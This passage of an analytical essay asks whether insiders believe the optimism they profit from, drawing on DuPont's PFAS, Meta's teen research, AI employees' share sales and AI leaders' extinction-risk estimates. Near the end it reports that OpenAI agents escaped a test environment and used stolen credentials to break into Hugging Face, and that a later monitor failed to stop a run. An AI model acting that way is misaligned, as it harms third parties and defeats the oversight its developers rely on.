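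Some executives in the room may not have known the chemical was dangerous. A memo about the meeting recorded a "consensus" that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, but left out important findings, so an executive who relied on it could have sincerely believed this. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm people.

They argue that silence was nevertheless profitable. In 1984 money, controlling the pollution would have cost about $19 million, and the penalties DuPont had paid by 2017 were worth about $100 million. Leaving aside any damage to its reputation, DuPont saved money by polluting as long as the chance of being caught was below

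19 ÷ 100 = 19 per cent.

Shapira and Zingales think the perceived chance of punishment was lower, because DuPont was punished only after several unlikely events. For example, Bilott was experienced at defending chemical companies, and West Virginia's highest court had just made it easier for people to sue over exposure to a poison. If four independent events each had an even chance, all four would happen about 6 per cent of the time. But DuPont might have been caught in some other way, so the true chance could have been higher. The calculation shows that executives who knew the danger could have profited from silence, not that any of them reasoned this way.

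The best evidence of wilful blindness comes from 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure to PFOA. Executives refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". If they had been confident that PFOA was harmless, they would have expected the study to help them in court.

Of the explanations, the separation between those who knew and those who decided and the fear of lawsuits fit the PFAS case best. The case also gives some support to the idea that it matters who suffers. DuPont protected its workers but not its neighbours, and the executives at headquarters in Delaware did not drink the water in West Virginia. But fear of liability could also explain that difference, since a sick worker could easily have blamed the company, whereas the neighbours had never heard of PFOA.

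Some of the DuPont employees who collected the water samples took them from their own taps. If plant managers switched to bottled water after 1984, that would be evidence of what they privately believed, comparable to a trader's house purchase.

DuPont mostly kept quiet, whereas the tobacco companies argued in public. Gaber and colleagues call DuPont's approach "the production of silence" rather than the manufacture of doubt. DuPont had less to dispute because outsiders knew so little about the chemical, although academic studies in the 1980s had begun to find liver damage in animals.

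In 2012, an independent panel set up under a legal settlement linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont settled about 3,500 personal claims for about $671 million in 2017. In August 2026, a federal judge approved more than $2.5 billion of settlements between New Jersey and DuPont, 3M and two other companies (Reuters, *New Jersey’s $2.5 billion ‘forever chemicals’ settlements*, 2026). In November, 3M agreed, without admitting liability, to pay up to $7.35 billion to as many as 120,000 people who say PFAS harmed them (Boone, *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion*, 2026).

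### Meta and teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied teenagers partly by asking them how its apps made them feel. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published some of the results, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A 2020 presentation stated more precisely that 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

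The Journal reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had cited it. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that, according to the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health.

He may have believed that. The company replied to the Journal that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Body image was the exception. A survey of teenagers' impressions also cannot show what caused their problems. But the findings were mixed, and Zuckerberg told Congress only about the favourable ones.

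A 2020 experiment by Meta is stronger evidence. According to a court filing by school districts suing Meta, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the project and dismissed the results as tainted by negative media coverage, although some of its own researchers defended them. One employee compared keeping quiet about the results to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had quit Facebook, which could have influenced their answers, and the experiment was not specifically about teenagers on Instagram.

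Meta's evidence left more room for sincere doubt than DuPont's animal tests or the tobacco research after 1964. Meta's researchers worried while its executives reassured the public, as happened at the tobacco companies. Most of the lawsuits came after this research, so fear of liability explains Meta's later caution better than it explains what Zuckerberg said in 2021. The documents are a biased sample because they were chosen by a critic of the company and by opposing lawyers.

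In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). A company that fails to take reasonable care can be negligent even if it doesn't know its product is harmful. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

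A second trial came closer to examining what Meta's executives knew. Four states accused Meta of hiding the risks to children's mental health (Ruwitch, *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial*, 2026). In August, about a week after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Zuckerberg had been expected to testify, but the settlement ended the trial first (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion, but that case concerned what it had told users about privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

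### Conditions to check in a new industry

Three conditions hold up reasonably well across the five industries.

1. *Informed outsiders disagree about the danger.* To check this, ask specialists with no stake in the product, or read what they wrote at the time. Where they disagree, many insiders may sincerely hold the favourable view. Where they agree, insiders who understand the subject will usually accept the bad news, whatever their company says.
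2. *The people who study the danger do not speak for the company.* Find out who received the research, who approved the public statements, and whether the researchers' reputations depend on people outside the company. Where the two groups are separate, a scientist's memo is weak evidence of what the chief executive believes.
3. *The company could be punished for what it admits or discovers.* Look for studies that managers cancelled or refused to fund, and for rules about what staff may write down. Where these exist, silence or denial reveals little about private belief, and some managers may be avoiding the answer.

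We cannot yet reliably tell whether insiders believe the optimism they profit from by looking at whether they would suffer if it were wrong. The risk of loss could make them more careful or make the truth harder to face, and the five industries differ in too many other ways to show which effect is stronger. A better test would compare people in similar jobs at the same company, some with most of their savings tied to its success and others with little at stake.

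## What AI employees' share sales show about their beliefs

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so much of many employees' wealth depends on the company's success. OpenAI's employees have been able to sell some of those shares since 2021, and Anthropic's since 2025. These sales resemble the managers' house purchases as a test of what insiders believe, but they test only one of two beliefs that matter.

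An AI employee may believe that the company will become more valuable and, separately, that its technology will not cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or comparable harm. Mortgage traders had less need to separate value from safety, because a bond likely to default was also a bad investment. But an AI system could be both valuable and dangerous, perhaps because it can do so much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly discussed the risk that AI may pose to human existence while leading a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

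### What OpenAI's employees sold

Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so many sell through a *tender offer*, an organised sale with rules about who may sell and how much. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites figures from the news site The Information showing that OpenAI completed at least eight share sales in five years and that its employees received more than $9 billion.

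Most of that money came from one sale in October 2025, when, according to Ghaffary (2025) in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 600 people sold shares and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 therefore sold about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total, and the other sellers averaged at most about $8.3 million each.

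OpenAI approved share sales of $10.3 billion, but employees sold only about two thirds of that, according to a CNBC report summarised in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Someone familiar with the deal told Ghaffary that the shortfall could mean employees were confident in the business. That is possible, but the person was anonymous and may have had an interest in making OpenAI look good.

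The $30 million limit also makes the amounts hard to interpret. An employee with $300 million of shares who sells the maximum keeps 90 per cent of them, while a colleague who sells all of a $5 million holding raises far less money but keeps no stake in the company. We would need to know how much each person owned to tell which of the 600 were giving up their whole stake and which were selling only part of it.

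By March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before new investment, so the sellers missed a gain of 46 per cent on the October price (ignoring any new shares issued in between). The sale is therefore no evidence that employees foresaw trouble that investors had missed. Employees could also have expected the rise and sold anyway, because they wanted to buy a house or did not want all their savings in one company.

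In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which relays a Bloomberg report and does not give the number of sellers. The share price was roughly the same as in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion on top of a valuation of $730 billion. In July investors trading among themselves had valued the company at around $908 billion, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). Employees accepted about 6 per cent less than some outsiders had been paying a month earlier. They may have been less optimistic than those outsiders, or they may have had no other permitted way to sell.

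The amount sold can also depend on how much the buyer agrees to buy. In a 2024 sale, OpenAI's staff could sell up to $2 billion of shares, but the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported. Even if employees had wanted to sell the full $2 billion, they could have sold only $1.6 billion unless OpenAI found another buyer.

### What Anthropic's employees kept

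Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has held fewer sales. Its first was in May 2025. In February 2026 it was planning another at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Outside investors were to buy $5–6 billion of shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least a year (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*).

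Anyone who kept their shares saw them more than double in value in the roughly four months to late May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. By July the few trades between private investors implied a value of $1.2 trillion. Brokers told Business Insider, whose report Dina summarises, that almost nobody was willing to sell.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's shareholders expected the company to be worth more, but it is weaker because they also had another reason to wait. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to list its shares on the stock market. Someone who expects to sell easily on an exchange within months has little reason to go through a broker now. The price of $1.2 trillion is also uncertain, because a few eager buyers can set the price when hardly anyone sells.

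The terms of a listing can also make employees' share sales hard to interpret. Companies usually impose a *lock-up*, a period after the listing when existing shareholders may not sell. In August Anthropic was working on a plan to let some shareholders sell in the listing itself, while considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. We can't infer an employee's beliefs from the fact that he holds shares during a lock-up, and if he sells just before it, he may only want cash for the months when he can't sell. OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June, but was later reported to be considering a delay, so its employees had less reason to count on selling soon.

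### What a proper test would need

A researcher would start with everyone who was allowed to sell, including those who sold nothing, and calculate each person's *take-up rate*, which is the value of the shares they sold divided by the value they could have sold. The two thirds reported for OpenAI is instead the share of an approved total, which may have been more or less than the eligible employees could sell under the $30 million limit.

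OpenAI also required employees to have held their shares for two years before selling, so recent hires could not take part. Counting them as employees who chose to keep their shares would overstate the staff's confidence.

The test also needs a control group, such as the staff of other private technology companies. If employees at OpenAI and at the payments company Stripe both sold 60 per cent of the shares they were allowed to sell, we would learn how rich people with shares in one company behave, rather than what they believe about AI. If OpenAI's staff sold 40 per cent and Stripe's sold 60 per cent, that would be some evidence that OpenAI's staff were more confident, provided that the two groups were similarly wealthy and their shares had risen by similar amounts.

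The published totals do not allow such a comparison. Mascarenhas noted in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* that OpenAI's early sales were similar in scale to those at SpaceX, which had been holding two sales a year, including one of $1.25 billion. But she compared total amounts rather than the fraction of their shares that employees sold. Carta, a company that keeps shareholder records, put sales by staff at private companies at about $1.7 billion in 2025. That figure must leave out OpenAI, whose October sale alone was nearly four times as large.

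Researchers would also have to allow for motives unrelated to the company's prospects. Like the bank executives, employees may sell to diversify or to pay tax. The need to pay tax can be more pressing at a private company because, as Wilson explains, the tax may fall due before staff can sell any shares. An employee who has promised to give away half his shares might sell early so that the charity can use the money sooner, or wait, hoping to make a larger gift.

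Records of what sellers bought next would help show what they believed. An employee who sold OpenAI shares and bought shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use, was probably still optimistic about the industry. One who put all the money into government bonds may have been more doubtful, or just cautious. Once an AI company is listed, its top executives will have to report their trades in its shares, and researchers can then study those trades as they studied bank executives' trades.

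### Why catastrophe risk cancels out

We would learn very little about whether employees expect a catastrophe even from a perfect study of share sales. Suppose an engineer has $1 million of shares and is deciding whether to keep them for five years. If there is no catastrophe, he expects the shares to be worth $1.5 million by then, compared with $1.2 million if he sells them and buys government bonds. If there is a catastrophe, neither will be worth anything to him.

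The table shows what he can expect from each choice. Each figure is the value without a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens.

| Chance of catastrophe | Keep the shares | Sell and buy bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.5 million | $1.2 million |
| 10% | $1.35 million | $1.08 million |
| 50% | $0.75 million | $0.6 million |
| 90% | $0.15 million | $0.12 million |

Keeping the shares is worth 25 per cent more in every row. If p is the chance of catastrophe, K the value of the kept shares without one and S the value of the bonds, he should keep the shares when

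(1 − p)K > (1 − p)S.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) leaves K > S, so the choice does not depend on the chance of catastrophe. An engineer who thinks catastrophe is impossible and one who thinks it is 90 per cent likely should choose the same way, provided they agree about what the company will be worth if there is no catastrophe. This holds even if they dislike financial risk, because that affects only how they compare the shares with the bonds when there is no catastrophe.

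The cancellation is less exact if AI is most dangerous when AI companies are most successful. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. The engineer's shares will be worth $3 million if it is fast and $0.6 million if it is slow, while the bonds will be worth $1.2 million either way. He also thinks fast progress has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and slow progress has none. In millions of dollars, keeping the shares is worth

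(0.5 × 0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.05,

and selling them is worth

(0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2) + (0.5 × 1.2) = 0.9.

He should still keep his shares, although he thinks the overall chance of catastrophe is one in four. The danger has made them less attractive, since without it they would be worth $1.8 million, compared with $1.2 million for the bonds. If he had been less confident in the company, the danger might have led him to sell. But an outsider who saw him sell could not tell whether he feared a catastrophe or just doubted the company's profits.

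The argument also assumes that a catastrophe would make all wealth worthless. An accident that killed thousands of people would not, but it could bring lawsuits and strict regulation that ruined the company responsible. Government bonds would keep most of their value. An employee who keeps most of his savings in his company's shares therefore probably does not expect the company to cause such an accident soon. He may still think it could cause a catastrophe so large that money would no longer matter.

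One more exception is that an employee who fears a catastrophe might sell his shares to fund work that could prevent it while there is still time. A large, early gift to safety research is much better evidence of worry than the sale that paid for it.

### Spending now or saving for later

The chance of catastrophe does matter when an employee chooses between spending his money and saving it, because savings are useful to him only if he survives to spend them.

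Imagine that he has $1 million to divide between the present and the future, and that each doubling of his spending in either period adds the same amount to his satisfaction. If he weights the two periods equally, apart from the risk of catastrophe, the fraction he should spend now is

1 ÷ (2 − p).

If the employee sees no risk of extinction, he spends half his wealth. With a 10 per cent risk he spends 53 per cent, with a 50 per cent risk 67 per cent and with a 90 per cent risk 91 per cent. Spending is therefore a better test of his beliefs than shareholding, but not a sensitive one. A researcher would struggle to tell whether someone who spends 53 per cent of his wealth fears extinction or just likes spending.

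Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long period. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. A 35-year-old who believed this would see a 45 per cent chance that his pension would be useless to him. Economists would add the yearly risk to his *discount rate*, the rate at which he values future money less than present money.

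*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this reasoning to whole markets. Transformative AI is AI that could greatly speed up economic growth but might also cause human extinction. People would save less if they expected to die, or if they expected to become much richer and wanted to enjoy some of that wealth now. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to persuade them to lend.

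A textbook formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, combines the two effects:

r = ρ + δ + γg.

In this formula, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of their spending and γ measures how much less they value extra money as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 per cent. A 3 per cent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 6 per cent, and so would growth of 5 per cent with no risk of extinction.

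In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably further off than many people thought, or that markets were badly wrong. Their argument is about what investors in general expect. AI employees are too few to move the world's interest rates much, so they could hold very different views without noticeably affecting those rates.

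The formula also shows why an employee's spending would be hard to interpret. Someone who stops paying into a pension may expect a catastrophe to kill them before 65, or may expect AI to make everyone so rich that a pension is unnecessary. Health habits might help to separate the two, since someone who expects a long and prosperous life has more reason to give up smoking than someone who expects to die early.

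Some people who expect transformative AI may save more because of it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's jobs and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Richer households control more of it, so people want to build up wealth before it arrives. An employee who feared having too little wealth in such an economy might save more, and might keep his AI shares in particular, even if he also thought there was a serious chance of extinction.

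Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to Chow and colleagues' argument because "economic growth" can take different forms. The form it takes also affects how much people want to save. If AI only makes present-day goods cheaper, a future fortune is worth less to someone who is already comfortable, but if it leads to expensive new treatments that add decades to people's lives, that person may want to save as much as possible.

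To use saving as a test, researchers would need data on employees' pension contributions, debts and spending, and the same data for people of the same age and wealth in other industries. Pension contributions may be the most useful, because the money is hard to withdraw early. But employers often match their staff's contributions, so even someone who doubts he will reach retirement may contribute enough to get the match. Total spending is harder to interpret, since people who have just sold $10 million of shares tend to spend more whatever they think of AI.

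Buying a house showed that a securitization manager was optimistic, but it would not tell us whether an AI employee is. An AI employee who buys a large house with a 30-year fixed-rate loan can enjoy it immediately and pay for most of it later. That suits both someone who expects to be around to own it for decades and someone who doubts that he will have to make the last payments.

### Exposure after quitting

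A securitization manager who expected a crash could protect himself by not buying a home. If he thought a $1 million condominium would lose 30 per cent of its value, staying out of the market saved him $300,000 whatever other buyers did, so his purchase was evidence of what he believed.

An AI employee cannot escape the risk of catastrophe by selling his shares and resigning. He would give up his pay but remain exposed to whatever his former colleagues build. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and that leaving would reduce it by one in a million. If he values his own life at $10 million, the extra safety is worth $10 to him. A selfish employee with these beliefs would stay in any job that paid noticeably better than the alternatives, and so would a selfish colleague who thought the danger was imaginary.

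The calculation changes if he cares about other people. Reducing the chance that 8 billion people die by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If he believed that quitting would reduce the risk by that much and still stayed, he would need another justification, such as that a less careful person would replace him or that his work makes the technology safer. Some employees have resigned over safety, but those who stay may agree with them about the size of the danger and disagree about how much one person can change.

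Bénabou's model of collective denial suggests that this position also makes self-deception easy. An AI employee who fools himself about the risk of extinction avoids the dread and hardly increases his own danger, whereas a securitization manager who fooled himself about house prices could lose his own savings.

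## What AI developers know and say about catastrophe risk

Tobacco and oil companies told the public that nobody had proved their products were dangerous. The leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology might kill everyone, but they keep building it. People accuse them of exaggerating their fears much more often than of hiding them.

An executive who admits that the danger is large can still profit from optimism. He can tell investors, regulators and recruits that his company will keep the technology under control, or that the technology is safer with his company than with a rival. We therefore need to separate what insiders believe about the danger from what they believe about their own ability to manage it.

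### How large they say the danger is

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in an essay that humanity needed to wake up.

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right, and gave his own estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more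 capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

OpenAI's leaders have said similar things. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has grasped the stakes (quoted in Willison 2026). On 9 September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

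The table gives Hubinger's estimate beside three others that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected.

| Person | Position | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Up to 20% | Human extinction |
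| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate, formerly at Google | 10–20% | Human extinction |

These figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's covers ten years, and Amodei's has no deadline and includes disasters that some people would survive. If a risk of 10 per cent per decade stayed constant, the risk over 30 years would be

1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent.

Hubinger may therefore be more worried than Amodei, although his number is less than half as large.

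The numbers also look more scientific than they are. As Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Readers who hear "10 per cent" from the head of a research team may mistake it for a measurement. The objection is a good reason to doubt Hubinger's forecast, but even a worthless forecast can accurately report what the forecaster thinks.

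Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. His warning is about systems that Anthropic does not yet sell, rather than its current products.

### Are the warnings sincere?

The people making these statements may simply be worried, or they may be advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Critics told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", though Abdullahi's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he was responding to Anthropic's warnings about lost jobs.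 When Hubinger posted his estimate, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. His account counts against the idea that the warnings are advertising, because in that case insiders should be calmer in private than in public. Hubinger and Marks backed him publicly, but they still worked for Anthropic and had more reason than he did to help its reputation. Axios's reporters found that the dozens of people they had spoken to inside the two companies sounded increasingly frightened. Those people knew they were talking to reporters, so this is weaker evidence than a private memo would be.

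Hubinger's post would also be strange as advertising, because a company that wants to seem both powerful and trustworthy would say it has a plan. Many people thought he had blundered by admitting there was none.

Advertising also doesn't explain why these people began to worry. In 2014, before OpenAI existed, Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI to try to build superhuman machine intelligence, Altman wrote on his blog that it was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Former OpenAI researchers who were worried about safety later founded Anthropic. The industry seems to have attracted people who were already worried, rather than made them worried. Commercial interest may still explain why public relations departments tolerate such talk, which no tobacco company would have done.

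A third reading is that insiders are sincere both in their worry and in their belief that their own company is the safest one to build the technology. This explains how someone can give a frightening estimate of the risk and still train a larger model. Of these two views, the belief about their own company is the one their rewards are most likely to have influenced.

### The optimism that pays

Anthropic can employ a researcher who puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent much more easily than one who thinks that the company itself is raising the risk and should close. The favourable claims that bring money, status and job security in this industry are therefore "we can manage it" and "better us than others".

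"Better us" depends on a comparison between two risks. If c is the chance of catastrophe while the company keeps building, and w is the chance if it withdraws and leaves the field to its rivals, an employee who cares only about preventing catastrophe should want it to continue when

c < w.

A small bias can change whether an employee thinks his company makes catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose an impartial observer would put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if the company continues (c) and 18 per cent if it stops (w), and so would want it to stop. In the experiment by Schwardmann and colleagues, debaters who prepared opposite sides ended up about 7 percentage points apart, or 3.5 points each if both moved equally. If an employee's job lowered his estimate of c by 3.5 points, he would put it at 16.5 per cent, below w, and conclude that his company was making the world safer. He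 would still tell an interviewer that the chance of catastrophe was about one in six, so he could be candid about the size of the danger while holding a motivated belief about his own part in it.

Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify continuing (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This is one man's impression, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

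If staff at two rival companies each believe that their own company builds AI most safely, at least one group is wrong. This does not prove that their pay biased them, because honest people disagree about which methods work. But if staff at every company reached the conclusion that suited their employer, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

When David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned in October 2026, he criticized an optimism that assumes people will sort problems out as they arise (News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns,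 Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it was improving its security and monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026)).

Optimism about iterative deployment can be sincere. The method worked tolerably well for chatbots, whose mistakes companies could usually correct afterwards. A mortgage lender in 2005 could point to several years of loans that had performed well, and OpenAI to a similar run of successful launches, but neither record covered the conditions in which their methods would fail.

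A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. Constantin reports that in the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision cost OpenAI revenue and gave its rivals time, so at least some people with power there took the tests seriously.

Other decisions suggest the opposite. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, and in May 2024 it dissolved the team after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded two more safety teams by February 2026, according to The Next Web. In August the Financial Times reported that it had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied (The Next Web's *OpenAI split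 up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)). A company can move safety staff into other teams without caring less about safety, so the broken promise of computing power is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the reorganisations are.

Amodei has also called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the idea. Someone who believed in "better us" would want this, because a company that slows down along with its rivals does not fall behind them. But a cynic could also support it if he expected it to fail, so Amodei's and Altman's support is weak evidence of what they believe until they give something up for it.

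### Private messages, filings and incidents

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case made many of the founders' early messages public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His private view of the danger then seems to have roughly matched what he wrote on his blog. He was also making the "better us" argument before OpenAI existed, so the company's later success cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made it harder to give up.

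The founders expressed more doubt in private than in public about whether they could trust one another with the technology. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, warned Musk that the structure they were discussing could give Musk absolute control over a superhuman AI. In the same message he told Altman that he and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment.

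Lawyers chose these messages, which is a usual weakness of court records. The lawsuit was about money and control rather than safety, so neither side had much reason to search for statements about extinction. The messages are also too old to show what OpenAI's executives think now.

The best evidence about private opinion in 2026 is Coxon's report that senior people are more frightened than they sound in the press. If he is right, there is a gap between their private and public views, as there was at the tobacco companies. But these executives seem to understate their fears in public, whereas tobacco executives who accepted the science in private publicly denied it.

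Securities filings are poor evidence of what insiders privately believe. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of the documents for a share sale, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of, usually without a probability. A warning about catastrophe may therefore reflect only legal caution. OpenAI gave early investors in its for-profit arm a more unusual warning, advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody could know what role money would play after the arrival of human-level AI. But its executives were saying similarly strange things in public, so there was no obvious gap between what the company told investors and what it told everyone else. It would be more revealing if a company described catastrophe as remote in a filing while its own forecasters put the probability at 10 per cent.

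Incidents also make it possible to compare what a company expected of its safeguards with what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published a detailed report in late August.

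The people who set up the test presumably did not expect the attack, since it embarrassed OpenAI and harmed another company. They most likely sincerely overestimated their safeguards, in which case their private view was as optimistic as the public one and both were wrong. Some banks made a similar mistake when they kept the mortgage securities they thought were safest.

华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of Robinson's essay, reports that OpenAI tightened its security after the incident but its defences soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but didn't shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before somebody stopped the training run by hand. Sincere overconfidence is a weaker excuse for this second failure, because the first had recently shown staff that their safeguards could fail. We would need the messages OpenAI's engineers exchanged between the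 two incidents to know whether anyone had privately predicted the second.

### People who resign

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current policy on catastrophic risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but he thought the company was moving from launch to launch too fast to be careful enough. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

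He does not seem to have hidden his doubts for years. On 10 September, less than a month before his essay appeared, he was still advertising for someone to edit OpenAI's safety publications. Perhaps he had hoped to fix the problem from inside and gave up. He may also have had doubts while he was overseeing the reports, but his argument that failures grow as models become more capable suggests that his opinion changed as they improved.

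Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone and that Anthropic has no adequate plan. Coxon left the industry, while Hubinger stayed and said the company was trying its best. They seem to differ about whether working there makes things better, and a salary might influence how someone answers that question. But someone who has just given up a career also has reasons to believe he was right, so leaving does not make a person impartial.

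Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", and that at least three other prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at about the same time.

People who resign in public are far from a random sample of employees. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom are very worried about catastrophe. Twenty of the worried employees leave, and ten of those publish their reasons. Of the other 900, 45 leave for ordinary reasons and one writes about it. Ten of the 11 published accounts would then be warnings, although only a tenth of the staff were very worried.

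If people who disagree with the leadership keep leaving, the staff will also become more optimistic on average without anyone changing their mind. *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, in The Decoder, reports that Altman told the New Yorker his "vibes" did not fit with much traditional AI safety work.

### Three dismissals

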